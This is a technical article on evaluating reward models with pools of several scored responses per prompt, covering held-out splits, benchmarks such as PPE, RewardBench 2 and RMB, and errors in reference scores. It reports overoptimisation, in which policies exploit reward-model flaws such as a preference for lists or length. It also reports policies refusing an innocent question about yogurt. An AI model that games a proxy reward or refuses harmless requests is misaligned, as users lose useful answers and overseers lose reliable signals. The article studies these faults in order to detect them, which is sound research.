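# Testing reward models on several scored responses per prompt

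## Reward models, preference pairs and what "held out" means

A reward model is a language model altered to return a number instead of text. The number estimates how much people would like a given response to a given prompt. Training a chatbot on human preferences requires scoring so many responses that having people read them all would be too slow and expensive. Instead, people compare a limited number of responses, and the reward model learns from their comparisons to score the rest.

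Reward models became common through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes RLHF in three steps. Developers train a language model to follow instructions, fit a reward model to human preferences, and then train the language model to write responses that the reward model scores highly. The language model that writes the responses is called the policy.

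All of this depends on the reward model correctly scoring responses it has never seen. One way to check is to sample several responses to each of many prompts, get an independent score (the reference score) for each response, and see how well it agrees with the reward model's score (the proxy score). Reference scores may come from people, a program that verifies answers, or another model.

### Training on pairs

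The training data is a collection of comparisons, each with a prompt $x$, a response $y_c$ that a labeller chose, and a response $y_r$ that the labeller rejected. According to *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026), labels usually come from people, a carefully prompted language model, or both. Developers make the reward model by adding a small layer to an existing language model. This layer turns the model's internal state at the last token of the response into a single number, $r(x,y)$.

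The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons, connects these numbers to the labels. It assumes that each item $i$ has a hidden strength $p_i > 0$, and that a judge prefers $i$ to $j$ with probability $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. Write each strength as $e^{r}$, divide top and bottom by the chosen response's term, and the probability that the labeller prefers $y_c$ becomes

$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_c)}}{e^{r(x,y_c)}+e^{r(x,y_r)}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r))}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)\big).$$

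Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 2 gives 88%. The loss for one pair is the negative logarithm of this probability:

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)\big).$$

The loss is about 0.13 when the chosen response's reward is 2 higher than the rejected response's, and about 2.13 when it is 2 lower. Training adjusts the model's weights to lower the average loss. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, describes this procedure as logistic regression on reward differences.

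Labellers often rank more than two responses at a time. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT, for which labellers ranked between four and nine responses per prompt. A ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. When the developers shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, because pairs from the same prompt are highly correlated and each response appears in several of them. Keeping all the pairs from a prompt in one batch solved the problem.

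Only the difference between two scores enters the loss, and both scores belong to the same prompt. Suppose someone adds 5 to the score of every response to one prompt. Every probability stays as it was. The same goes for any quantity $f(x)$ that depends on the prompt alone:

$$[r(x,y_1)+f(x)]-[r(x,y_2)+f(x)] = r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2).$$

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) relies on this cancellation to train a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. A normalising term depends only on the prompt, so it drops out. *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* (2023) restates the underlying lemmas that two reward functions differing only by a function of the prompt, $f(x)$, give the same preference probabilities and lead to the same optimal policy in RLHF.

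Developers often shift a reward model's scores so that a chosen set of responses averages 0. InstructGPT's developers used responses written by labellers, while Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used the initial policy's responses. But each shift adds the same constant to the scores on every prompt, so it doesn't remove offsets that vary between prompts. A response that scores 3 on one prompt is therefore not necessarily better than one that scores 1 on another.

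### How developers use the score

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-n sampling, which draws $n$ responses to a prompt, scores each one, and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Only the order of the scores matters, and the policy does not change. Lambert, in *Rejection Sampling*, notes that the "Pro" tiers of chat products often use related techniques, spending extra computation on a single answer. He distinguishes best-of-n from rejection sampling, in which the developer then trains the policy on the responses it kept.

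In RLHF, the policy writes a response to a training prompt, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring responses more probable. InstructGPT's developers used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how far the policy moves in each update. Many small updates can still move it far from the initial policy, and KL distance measures how far. For each response the trained policy writes, the ratio of interest is its probability under the trained policy divided by its probability under the initial one. KL distance is the average of the natural logarithm of this ratio, measured in nats. It is zero when training has not changed how probable the policy's responses are.

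Developers often subtract a penalty for KL distance from the reward. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an early application of RLHF to summaries of Reddit posts, gives two reasons for this. The penalty discourages the policy from collapsing onto one kind of output, and it keeps the summaries from drifting too far from those the reward model was trained on. Without some such restraint, developers risk overoptimisation, which means selecting or training on the proxy score so hard that the reference score levels off or falls. This happened in the summarisation work, where light training improved the summaries but heavy training made them worse.

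### Why validation pairs are not enough

Developers usually test a reward model on pairs held out from the same collection as the training pairs. Gao and colleagues generated 100,000 comparisons and held out 10%. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) splits UltraFeedback, a public preference collection, into 53,748 pairs for training, 5,375 for validation and 1,728 for testing. The main metric on such a held-out set is pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs that the reward model ranks correctly.

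That would be a fair test if the reward model were then used to score more pairs of the same kind, but best-of-1,000 keeps the response with the highest proxy score out of 1,000 for each prompt. The 1,728 test pairs contain 3,456 responses, so even if the same policy had written them all, only three or four would be likely to rank that high. An error confined to such responses barely changes the measured accuracy. But if the reward model greatly overrates one response in a thousand, best-of-1,000 will more often than not select such a response.

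*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), from the AI company Anthropic, describes a reward model that reached 86% on a set of comparisons about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. In its worst mistake, the model scored a fluent but subtly wrong account of US presidential elections well above an admission of not knowing. Anthropic's researchers had written the wrong account, and the training pairs contained only responses written by models.

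They also tested the top of the range by keeping only pairs in which both responses scored above a threshold. Accuracy fell as the threshold rose. They attribute this partly to a shortage of very good responses in the training data, and partly to good responses being harder to tell apart and high scores tending to lie close together. Whatever the cause, the lower accuracy is the relevant one for a developer who means to select from the top of the range.

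The gap also appears before any selection. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained five reward models that differed in where their training pairs came from. A separate, high-quality reward model, usually called a gold reward model, supplied all the labels and stood in for the true preferences. The reward model trained only on UltraFeedback's responses ordered 76.2% of UltraFeedback pairs correctly. It ordered 58.7% correctly, where guessing would give 50%, on pairs of responses from Pythia-2.8B, the small policy that the researchers intended to train. The reward model trained only on that policy's responses ordered 63.0% of UltraFeedback pairs and 66.0% of the policy's pairs correctly. Anyone choosing among the five by accuracy on UltraFeedback would have picked the one that did worst on the policy's responses.

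Some of the drop from 76.2% to 58.7% probably reflects harder pairs rather than unfamiliar responses. Even the reward model trained on the policy's own responses got only 66.0% on the pairs where accuracy fell to 58.7%, which suggests that those pairs are harder to order.

Ordinary validation still has some value. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that reward models with equal validation loss are about equally robust to best-of-1,000 selection, regardless of model size and data size. But they drew their validation pairs from the policy, so the pairs resembled the responses that best-of-n would later choose among. Pairs from a public collection usually don't match a developer's own policy in this way.

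### The table of scores

A test closer to how the reward model is used in practice uses a table with one row per prompt. Each row holds $M$ responses sampled for that prompt, called the response pool, and each response has a proxy score and a reference score. Lambert arranges the proxy scores in the same kind of matrix to choose which responses to train on, but testing the reward model also requires the reference scores.

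The example row below has $M = 6$ and invented numbers, and is split over two lines. The prompt is "Why is the sky blue?", and the reference scores are human ratings from 0 to 10.

| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 | Response 4 | Response 5 | Response 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy score | 0.4 | 1.9 | −0.7 | 2.6 | 1.1 | −0.2 |
| Reference score | 5 | 8 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 2 |

Six responses make 15 pairs, and the proxy score puts 11 of them in the right order, an accuracy of 73%, which would seem decent. But best-of-6 keeps response 4, whose reference score of 4 is below the row's average of 4.7, so picking at random would do better on average. With only the first three responses, best-of-3 would have kept response 2, the best in the row. A preference collection might contain just one pair from this prompt, say responses 2 and 3. The reward model orders that pair correctly, but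 the pair doesn't show that the model overrates response 4. With all six responses scored, a developer can use the same row to calculate pairwise accuracy, rank agreement and a point on the best-of-n curve for each $n$ up to 6.

Proxy scores have to be compared only between responses to the same prompt. Lambert works through an example with five prompts and four responses to each, and compares taking the top response for each prompt with taking the top five overall. The overall list includes two responses to the third prompt and none to the fifth. That may be acceptable for gathering training data, but it would be a mistake when testing the reward model, because adding a constant to all of a prompt's scores doesn't change the training loss. The fifth prompt's low scores could reflect poor responses or just an arbitrary offset.

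### Four things to hold out

"Held out" means that some part of the test data played no role in training or selecting the reward model. That part can be one or more of the prompts, the responses, the policy that wrote the responses, and the source of the labels. The usual validation pairs have new responses, and also new prompts if the developer splits the collection by prompt, but the policies and labellers are generally the same as in training.

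InstructGPT's developers held out prompts by user ID, so that no one whose prompts went into training also contributed to the validation or test sets. This is stricter than a random split, which can put similar requests from one user in both the training and test sets. Held-out prompts can also be a different kind of text from the training prompts. The summarisation researchers trained their reward models on Reddit posts and tested them on summaries of news articles, where the larger model agreed with labellers 66.5% of the time, compared with 66.9% agreement between labellers.

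A reward model can be given new responses to prompts that were in its training data. During RLHF at Anthropic, the policy wrote new responses to 137,000 prompts from the comparison data and to 369,000 prompts generated by a language model. The reward model could have already been trained on the 137,000 prompts, but with different responses.

Anthropic also used reward models to score responses from new policies. Almost all of the comparisons used to train the reward models came from models with 52 billion parameters, but the researchers then used the reward models to train much smaller policies, whose responses tended to look unlike anything in the comparisons. Policies more than fifty times smaller still improved, but their training was less stable, and the researchers thought this mismatch was probably the reason.

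InstructGPT's developers held out the source of labels by splitting their labellers into five groups, training reward models on four groups and testing them on the fifth. Accuracy was 69.6% on labels from the held-out group and 72.4% on labels from the groups used in training. The drop is small, but the labellers all belonged to one team of about 40 contractors who had done well on the same screening test.

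A second reward model can replace new labellers if it has a different origin. Anthropic split its comparisons into halves, trained a reward model on each, and used one to train a policy and the other to evaluate it. The halves shared no comparisons, but they came from the same data collection, and the researchers warned that the two reward models might fail in the same places. Reward models with less in common can disagree outright. In *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026), policies trained with a heavy weight on harmlessness refused innocent questions, including one about the health benefits of yogurt. The reward model used in training rewarded those refusals, but the held-out reward model penalised them. Testing on new prompts would not have exposed the fault if the training reward model had still supplied the scores.

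## Collecting the prompts and sampled responses

Before anyone scores a response, the tester has to choose the prompts, the policy that answers them, the sampling temperature and the number of responses per prompt. The tester also decides which rows to discard and how to keep the test prompts separate from the training data. Mistakes in these choices are hard to fix later because analysis can't recover responses that were never sampled.

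### Choosing the prompts

Test prompts should resemble the requests the policy will receive in use. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that most of InstructGPT's prompts came from customers trying out an earlier version of the model. One customer can send hundreds of near-identical requests, so the developers removed prompts that shared a long opening with another prompt and took at most 200 from any one user.

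Requests like these often have no answer that a program can check. To get reference scores with little effort, a tester can instead take prompts from a benchmark with checkable answers, such as a set of mathematics problems. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) object in *RewardBench 2* that developers use the same benchmarks to measure finished policies. A developer who picks a reward model for its results on a set of problems can no longer use that set as an independent check on the trained policy.

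About 70% of the prompts in RewardBench 2 are previously unreleased requests that people typed to chatbots, mostly from a collection called WildChat. Malik and colleagues compared their prompts with 20 widely used evaluations to rule out overlap, and cut the initial set from about 3,000 prompts to 1,865.

### Sampling the responses

If a developer plans to use the reward model on one policy's responses, they should sample the pool of test responses from that policy. Razin and colleagues found that a reward model's accuracy on other models' responses can be a poor guide to how well it scores that policy's responses.

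Temperature controls how varied the responses are. A language model writes one token at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution. Sampling at temperature $T$ raises every probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales them to add up to 1. Suppose two tokens are possible, with probabilities of 80% and 20% at $T=1$. The more likely token has a probability of 88% at $T=0.7$ and 99.9% at $T=0.2$. As $T$ approaches 0, the language model writes practically the same response every time, so a pool of 32 responses gives the reward model nothing to choose between.

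The right temperature for a test is usually the one the developer will sample at. A higher temperature may add some very bad responses that are easy to spot, which would raise pairwise accuracy even though the reward model is no better. Variety matters more when collecting training data. When Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) generated responses for training policies in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, they drew a new temperature of up to 1.3 for each response.

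The number of responses per prompt, $M$, sets the largest n on the best-of-n curve, so a pool of 32 responses can't be used to measure best-of-64. Larger pools are also more likely to include rare responses. If a policy writes a certain kind of bad response once in a hundred attempts, a pool of 4 has a 4% chance of containing one, and a pool of 32 has a 28% chance. On a fixed budget, larger pools mean fewer prompts, and the better choice depends on what the developer wants to predict.

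### PPE, step by step

Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), a benchmark by Frick and colleagues, has two parts. One contains 16,038 human votes between pairs of responses, usually from different models. The other contains pools of responses with checkable answers.

The prompts come from five existing benchmarks: MMLU Pro (general knowledge), MATH (mathematics), GPQA (graduate-level science), MBPP Plus (Python programming) and IFEval (following explicit instructions). Responses to each benchmark can be checked automatically, for example by running code against tests or comparing the final answer with the known one. The researchers sampled responses from two open-weight models, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B, and two commercial ones, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku.

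For each model and benchmark, Frick and colleagues picked 500 prompts at random, or used all of them if the benchmark had fewer. The model answered each prompt 32 times, giving 16,000 responses for a full set. They chose 32 to get a wide range of responses and to test resistance to overoptimisation. They note that selecting among 32 responses moves the output about as far from the initial policy, in KL distance, as PPO training does.

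On MBPP Plus, some models wrote nearly the same program every time and mostly ignored an instruction to think step by step, so the researchers changed the prompt to ask for comments explaining each part of the code. This made the responses longer and more varied. For MATH, they replaced plain text matching with a symbolic solver, so that 1¾ and 7/4 count as the same answer.

After checking every response, they threw out any row in which the model got all 32 right or all 32 wrong, since the reward model's choice can't change the result. They also dropped rows with fewer than 10% or more than 90% correct, except for some benchmarks with very few valid options. For a row of 32, this means keeping those with 4 to 28 correct responses. The lower limit is meant to exclude lucky guesses, where a model picks the right option after nonsensical reasoning, and the upper limit excludes prompts that are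 too easy.

They drew 128 of the remaining rows at random for each combination of model and benchmark. Four models and five benchmarks would give 2,560 rows, but some combinations had fewer than 128 left, so the final collection has 2,555 rows and 81,760 responses.

Frick and colleagues count these rows as 2,555 prompts. But they drew a separate random sample from the benchmarks for each model, so one question can appear in up to four rows, each with a different model's responses.

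### What the filter does to an average score

In a hypothetical set of 100 prompts, the policy always answers 40 correctly, never answers 30 correctly, and answers the other 30 correctly half the time. A reward model selects one response from each prompt's pool, and on the prompts with mixed results it selects a correct one 70% of the time.

| | Prompts | Correct if chosen at random | Correct if the reward model chooses |
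|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 40 | 100% | 100% |
| Always wrong | 30 | 0% | 0% |
| Right half the time | 30 | 50% | 70% |
| All prompts | 100 | 55% | 61% |

A tester who filters first keeps only the mixed prompts and reports 70%, a gain of 20 points over choosing at random. A developer who uses this reward model on all the prompts gains 6 points. The filtered figure is better for comparing reward models, because the other 70 prompts add the same amount to every model's score, but it is a poor estimate of how often users will get a correct answer. The tester can convert between the two figures only by recording how many prompts the filter removed.

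PPE's 10% limit also removes rows where the choice matters. If 3 of 32 responses are correct, choosing at random succeeds 9% of the time, while a perfect reward model would succeed every time. Best-of-n can improve accuracy most on such questions. Lucky guesses are a problem with multiple-choice questions but much less so with mathematics problems or code, so a tester might reasonably keep these rows for mathematics and code.

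Filtering also complicates comparisons between policies. PPE's filter ran separately on each model, so the rows for two models contain different questions and may have different shares of correct responses. Athene-RM-70B, the highest-scoring reward model on PPE's pools, selected a correct response out of 32 in 68% of cases with Gemma's responses and 61% with Claude 3 Haiku's, averaged over the five benchmarks. This gap may come from the filtering rather than from Haiku's responses being harder to judge. The average for a random choice should appear beside each score.

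A subtler problem comes from filtering on the same responses that the test will use. Suppose a policy answers a question correctly 5% of the time, and the filter requires at least 4 correct responses out of 32. About 7% of pools will pass by luck, and those pools will overstate the policy's accuracy on the question by more than a factor of two. The tester can avoid this by filtering on one batch of responses and testing on another.

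### Rows with several sources

In RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues put one good response beside three bad ones, and the reward model has to give the good one the highest score. Choosing at random succeeds 25% of the time, compared with 50% on a pair. The responses come from 20 models and from human writers, and the method varies across six domains:

- **Factuality (475 prompts).** Some responses are ordinary ones, and others come from models instructed to make subtle factual errors. Two language models judge each response, and Malik and colleagues use it only if both agree.
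- **Precise instruction following (160).** Each prompt has an added constraint, such as answering without the letter u. A program checks which responses obey it.
- **Mathematics (183).** The researchers used majority voting to find candidate rows with one correct and three incorrect responses, then checked every row by hand.
- **Safety (450).** Written rubrics set out when a model should refuse, and the researchers checked all the rows by hand.
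- **Focus (495).** A language model rewrites the prompt slightly, and the responses to the rewritten versions become the bad ones. In one row the user asks about the reasons for and against using the atomic bomb in 1945, and a bad response discusses its effects on postwar international relations instead.
- **Ties (102).** Prompts such as "Name a color of the rainbow" have several right answers, so the format of one good response against three bad doesn't apply. The reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one, without strongly preferring one right answer to another.

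In *RMB*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2024) also took most of their prompts from WildChat, 2,134 for helpfulness and 1,021 for harmlessness. They filtered by difficulty differently from PPE, dropping helpfulness prompts that Vicuna-7B, a fairly weak model, already answered well and harmlessness prompts that an early Mistral model answered safely. They sampled responses from 14 models, 12 for each half of the benchmark, at a temperature of 0.2. At that setting one model's responses would barely differ, so most of the variety comes from using different models. GPT-4 then scored every response on a five-point scale.

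The scores determine what goes into RMB's best-of-N set. Each entry has a winner and a list of losers, and a response can be a winner if it scored higher than at least two others. A reward model passes an entry only if it ranks the winner above every loser. The set has 2,109 entries for helpfulness and 1,677 for harmlessness.

A winner under this rule doesn't have to be the best response to its prompt. If five responses score 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, the one that scored 3 qualifies as a winner against the bottom two. A reward model could pass that entry while badly overrating the response that scored 4, because the entry doesn't include that response. Best-of-n selection from all five would reveal the error.

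| | Source of prompts | Responses in a row | Who wrote them |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPE pools | Five existing benchmarks | 32 | One of four models |
| RewardBench 2 | Mostly new requests from users | 4, except in Ties | 20 models and human writers |
| RMB best-of-N set | Mostly requests from users | One winner and at least two losers | 14 models |

Only PPE fills each row by sampling a single policy. When different models write the good and bad responses, a reward model can get many rows right by recognising the stronger model's style, without assessing whether the content is correct. Style is much less useful when one model wrote every response in the row. Frick and colleagues argue that researchers who damage a response on purpose, or change the prompt to force a mistake, decide what the mistake looks like, whereas a sampled pool contains the mistakes that the policy makes by itself.

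PPE's single-policy pools also have a drawback, because they rely on automatic checks to label tens of thousands of responses, and such checks don't exist for most of what people ask chatbots. RewardBench 2 and RMB cover a much wider range of requests. But researchers chose the share of good responses in their rows, so a developer who wants to know how much best-of-4 would improve a particular policy has to sample that policy instead of relying on either score.

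### Splitting by prompt

A developer who is still training the reward model, or choosing among several, needs to split the prompts into one set for that work and another for the final test. All the responses to a prompt, and all the pairs made from them, should go in the same set.

Pairs from the same prompt share responses. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* gives this as a reason InstructGPT's reward model overfitted when trained on shuffled pairs. In a ranking of nine responses, each response appears in eight of the 36 pairs, so one pass through the shuffled data trains on it eight times.

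The same repetition ruins a test if the developer splits the data by pair. Suppose each of the 36 pairs has a 10% chance of going into the test set, and responses A and B form a test pair. Response A appears in seven other pairs, so the reward model has not trained on A only if all seven are also in the test set. The chance of that is $0.1^7$, or one in ten million, and it is the same for B, so the model has almost certainly trained on both responses. With four responses per prompt, A appears in only two other pairs, but the model has still trained on both responses in 98% of the test pairs.

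The training pairs can also reveal the order of a test pair. If the labeller ranked C between A and B, the training set may contain the pairs "A beats C" and "C beats B", and a reward model that fits both must score A above B. In a ranking of nine, 28 of the 36 pairs have at least one response in between. A reward model could therefore do very well on this test by memorising the responses, yet do no better than guessing on a new prompt.

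Splitting by prompt removes this leak, but the developer still has to decide when two prompts count as the same. PPE's rows need to be grouped by question, because up to four rows can share the same question. Zhou and colleagues measured how similar their prompts were in meaning and kept only those with low overlap. InstructGPT's split by user also helps keep similar prompts from ending up in both the training and test data.

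With a public benchmark, the developer may not control the split. Other people may have already trained their reward models on its prompts, which Frick and colleagues call "a very real possibility" for PPE. They suggest collecting new human votes and adding new benchmarks over time.

### Pools that have already supplied training pairs

Prompts can leak less obviously when a reward model's training data came from response pools. In *West-of-N*, Pace, Mallinson and colleagues (2024) sampled 64 responses to each prompt at a temperature of 0.7 and used an existing preference model to pick the best and the worst. Each pair became a training example for a new reward model, with no human label. On Reddit summaries, adding these pairs raised accuracy on held-out human comparisons from 70.9% to 72.5%.

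*Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) describes best-of-n sampling as a widely used way to build preference pairs. Developers pair the best response with the worst, or often with a random one from the rest of the pool.

Testing on the stored pools leaks training data into the test, though the pools are otherwise well suited to it, with dozens of responses per prompt from a single policy. Training used only two of the 64 responses to each prompt, but one of them is the response that the reward model learned to score highly, and it is a candidate in every best-of-64 run on that pool. If the reward model selects it, the result mostly reproduces the older model's label. The effect shrinks at smaller $n$, since a random draw of 8 responses from the 64 includes that one only one time in eight. The leak can therefore distort the shape of the best-of-n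 curve as well as its height.

Dropping these prompts from the test is safer than deleting the two responses. Deletion removes the responses that the older model ranked highest and lowest in every pool, and the reward model has still trained on the prompt. If prompts are scarce, the tester can sample new pools for them and report the results as new responses to prompts seen in training.

### Existing datasets and training logs

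Some preference datasets already contain several rated responses per prompt. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) reuses Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations, as a test set. Each instruction in the set has 2.85 human-ranked responses on average. The researchers measured pairwise accuracy and how often a response the model rated 5 out of 5 was the one people ranked highest.

Having few responses per prompt limits what a tester can do with such data. Three responses make only three pairs, and the best-of-n curve ends at $n=3$. InstructGPT-style rankings would extend the curve to between $n=4$ and $n=9$. The responses also rarely come from the developer's own policy. Reward models often train on public preference datasets, so the tester should check the training data before treating such a dataset as held out.

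Responses in reinforcement-learning logs are closer to those of the developer's own policy. Some training algorithms, such as group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), sample a group of responses to each prompt and raise the probability of those with above-average rewards for the group. If the developer saves every group with its rewards, the log has the same layout as a table of response pools, and it may hold far more rows than anyone would pay to sample for a test.

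The logged rewards are proxy scores from the reward model that trained the policy. If the tester uses them as the reference for that same reward model, agreement will be meaningless because the tester is comparing the model's scores with themselves. The exception is a run in which a program checked the answers, since the logged values then record whether each response passed.

To validate PPE, Frick and colleagues sampled 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts, 128,000 in all, and had nine reward models score them. They built a separate training set for each reward model, using its highest-scoring response to each prompt as the preferred one, and trained policies on these sets. These proxy scores alone could show where the reward models disagree, but finding out which of them is right would require a reference score for each response.

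Before reusing a log, a tester should check a few other things. The policy changes during training, so groups from early and late in a run effectively come from different policies. The logged number may not be the raw proxy score, because some training code subtracts a KL penalty or the group's average before saving it. The reward model may also have been trained on similar responses. InstructGPT's developers, for example, collected some of their comparisons from policies already trained with PPO. Finally, the log may contain only the highest-scoring response from each group, not the full pool.

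Adding reference scores to a sample of groups makes the log usable as a test. The tester should pick prompts at random and score every response to each one. Scoring only the responses with high logged rewards would take less work, but it would miss good responses that the reward model had underrated.

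## Choosing the reference score

A tester can take reference scores from people, a program, a judge model (a language model prompted to grade responses) or a gold reward model. The choice affects the cost, the kinds of prompt the test can cover, and what a good result means.

| Source | Cost | What it can grade | What close agreement shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | High: 1,000 prompts with 8 responses each need 8,000 ratings | Anything the raters understand | The reward model predicts these raters' preferences |
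| Program | Very low once someone has written the checks | Known answers, code with tests, explicit constraints | The reward model scores correct responses above incorrect ones |
| Judge model | At least one model call per response or pair | Almost any text | The reward model predicts this judge's verdicts under this prompt |
| Gold reward model | One short model run per response | Any text, but less reliably when it differs from the training data | In a synthetic experiment, the reward model has learned the preferences that produced its labels |

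### Typical errors

Raters disagree with each other and miss factual errors when they don't look things up. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, required annotators to use a search engine when checking facts and to have a language model run any code. Annotators could consult language models but had to make the final judgement themselves. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, note that people usually find comparisons easier and more reliable than absolute scores. A pool of 8 responses contains 28 pairs, but a consistent rater can sort it with at most 17 comparisons.

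A program that scores responses applies the same rule every time, but the rule may be too narrow. Faulty code can pass incomplete tests, and a lucky guess counts as correct. Frick and colleagues assume that experts would always prefer a correct response to an incorrect one. This assumption is reasonable for mathematics, but a pass-or-fail score can't distinguish a clear correct solution from an unreadable correct one.

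Judge models can grade both, but their accuracy depends heavily on the prompt and the task. In Frick and colleagues' tests, Claude 3.5 picked the correct response in 86% of mathematics pairs with one grading prompt and 63% with another. It did little better than guessing on programming pairs with either prompt. Newer judges are more accurate, but their accuracy still varies between datasets. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 averaged 92% on pairs from RewardBench 2 and 71% on pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a set of safety preferences.

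Comparing every pair also takes many judgements, since a pool of 32 responses has 496 pairs. Frick and colleagues gave their judges only five pairs from each pool. A judge can instead score responses one at a time, often with a rubric, a written list of criteria. A rubric makes the standard explicit, but if it lists only basic faults, every good response will get full marks. In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trace overoptimisation to reward models' failure to tell excellent responses from merely great ones, and recommend building rubrics around the differences between great responses.

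For some tasks, a specialised evaluation model is a good alternative to a general judge. *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) tested a small translation metric from 2022 on difficult pairs of translations. The metric picked the translation people had rated higher in 86% of English-to-Chinese pairs, compared with 80% for GPT-4o. For Chinese-to-English pairs, it did so 59% of the time, compared with 77% for GPT-4o.

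In a synthetic experiment, such as Gao and colleagues' study of overoptimisation, the gold reward model's scores are correct by definition. When a tester uses the same model to grade responses for real users, it can be wrong like any other reward model.

### Independent errors

Suppose a reward model orders a share $a$ of pairs correctly and the reference orders a share $e$ wrongly. They agree on a pair when both are right or both are wrong. If their errors are independent, the measured accuracy is

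$$a(1-e)+(1-a)e = \tfrac{1}{2}+(1-2e)\left(a-\tfrac{1}{2}\right).$$

With $e = 0.2$, a reward model with a true accuracy of 90% has a measured accuracy of 74%, and one with a true accuracy of 80% has a measured accuracy of 68%, so the gap between them shrinks from 10 points to 6. A perfect reward model would score 80%.

As long as $e$ is below 0.5 and the same for both reward models, the better one still does better on average, but the smaller gap is harder to detect. With a separate sample of independent pairs for each reward model, telling these two apart takes about four and a half times as many pairs as with a perfect reference.

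We can roughly estimate $e$ from how often raters agree. Gehrmann quotes 73% agreement between people judging whether a summary was supported by its source article. Two equally reliable raters with independent errors agree with probability $(1-e)^2+e^2$, so 73% agreement implies that each is wrong about 16% of the time. Taking the majority verdict of three such raters would cut the error to about 7%.

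A tester who knows $e$ can recover the true accuracy from the measured accuracy $m$:

$$a = \frac{m-e}{1-2e}.$$

This correction is sensitive to the estimate of $e$. A measured accuracy of 74% becomes 90% if $e$ is 0.20, but 98% if $e$ is 0.25. The tester should also report the uncorrected accuracy.

Errors in the reference score are plausibly independent of the reward model's errors when they come from a rater's slips, or from random variation when a judge scores the same response repeatedly. Independence is much less plausible when a response makes a false claim fluently, because that can cause errors in both scores.

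### Shared errors

Let $c$ be the share of pairs that the reward model and the reference both get wrong. They disagree only on pairs that exactly one of them gets wrong, so the measured accuracy is

$$1-\big[(1-a-c)+(e-c)\big] = a-e+2c.$$

This is higher than the true accuracy whenever $c$ is more than half of $e$, that is, when the reward model shares more than half of the reference's errors. The table below keeps $e$ at 20%.

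| | True accuracy | Both wrong | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, independent errors | 90% | 2% | 74% |
| Model B, independent errors | 80% | 4% | 68% |
| Model B, errors mostly shared with the reference | 80% | 12% | 84% |

In the last row, Model B appears 10 points better than Model A but is really 10 points worse. More pairs won't fix this, because every pair has the same bias.

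The problem is worse with best-of-n, which tends to select responses that the reward model overrates. If the reference overrates the same responses, the best-of-n curve can keep rising while the quality of the selected responses falls.

### Reward models that agree on wrong answers

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, measured how much reward models overrate responses selected by other reward models. They pretrained five T5 language models at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. Models of the same size differed only in their random seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of pretraining text. They then fine-tuned each model five times with different seeds, giving 25 reward models for each size and task.

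The 25 reward models performed almost equally well on validation pairs. The largest ones averaged 71.4% accuracy on Reddit summaries, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. The researchers then used each model to select the best of up to 64 summaries, and scored the selected summary with the other models.

| Who scores the selected summary (3-billion-parameter models) | n = 1 | n = 16 | n = 64 |
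|---|---|---|---|
| The reward model that selected it | 0.67 | 2.45 | 2.88 |
| Reward models with the same pretraining | 0.67 | 2.26 | 2.63 |
| Reward models with different pretraining | 0.67 | 2.02 | 2.35 |

At $n=64$, the gain over a random summary is 1.96 when measured by graders with the same pretraining and 1.68 when measured by graders with different pretraining. A tester who happened to pick a closely related grader would measure a 17% larger gain. Even the lower figure could be too high, because all the graders learned from the same preference data.

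Two reward models with the same pretraining chose the same summary out of 64 in 43% of cases, compared with 26% for models with different pretraining. Random choices would match less than 2% of the time.

Varying the pretraining of reward models did not remove errors that had other causes. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained policies to be helpful assistants, the share of responses formatted as lists rose to roughly 50% with three of the five differently pretrained reward models. In the preference data, lists made up about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses. Policies trained on Reddit summaries wrote much longer summaries, and policies trained for factual consistency wrote short summaries with few numbers. All the reward models for a task rewarded the same patterns, so comparing their scores would not have exposed the errors.

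Averaging the five scores helped only partly. When the best of 64 Reddit summaries was chosen by the average score of five differently pretrained models, it beat the initial policy's summary 90% of the time, compared with 85% for a single model. But a policy trained on the average score of the helpfulness models also wrote lists about half the time.

Each reward model adds an arbitrary offset to its scores for a prompt, which can affect how a reference combining several models ranks the responses. Taking the mean avoids this problem, since the offsets shift every response to the prompt equally. A median or minimum can take its value from a different model for each response, so the offsets may change the order. Eisenstein and colleagues addressed this by adding a training penalty that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

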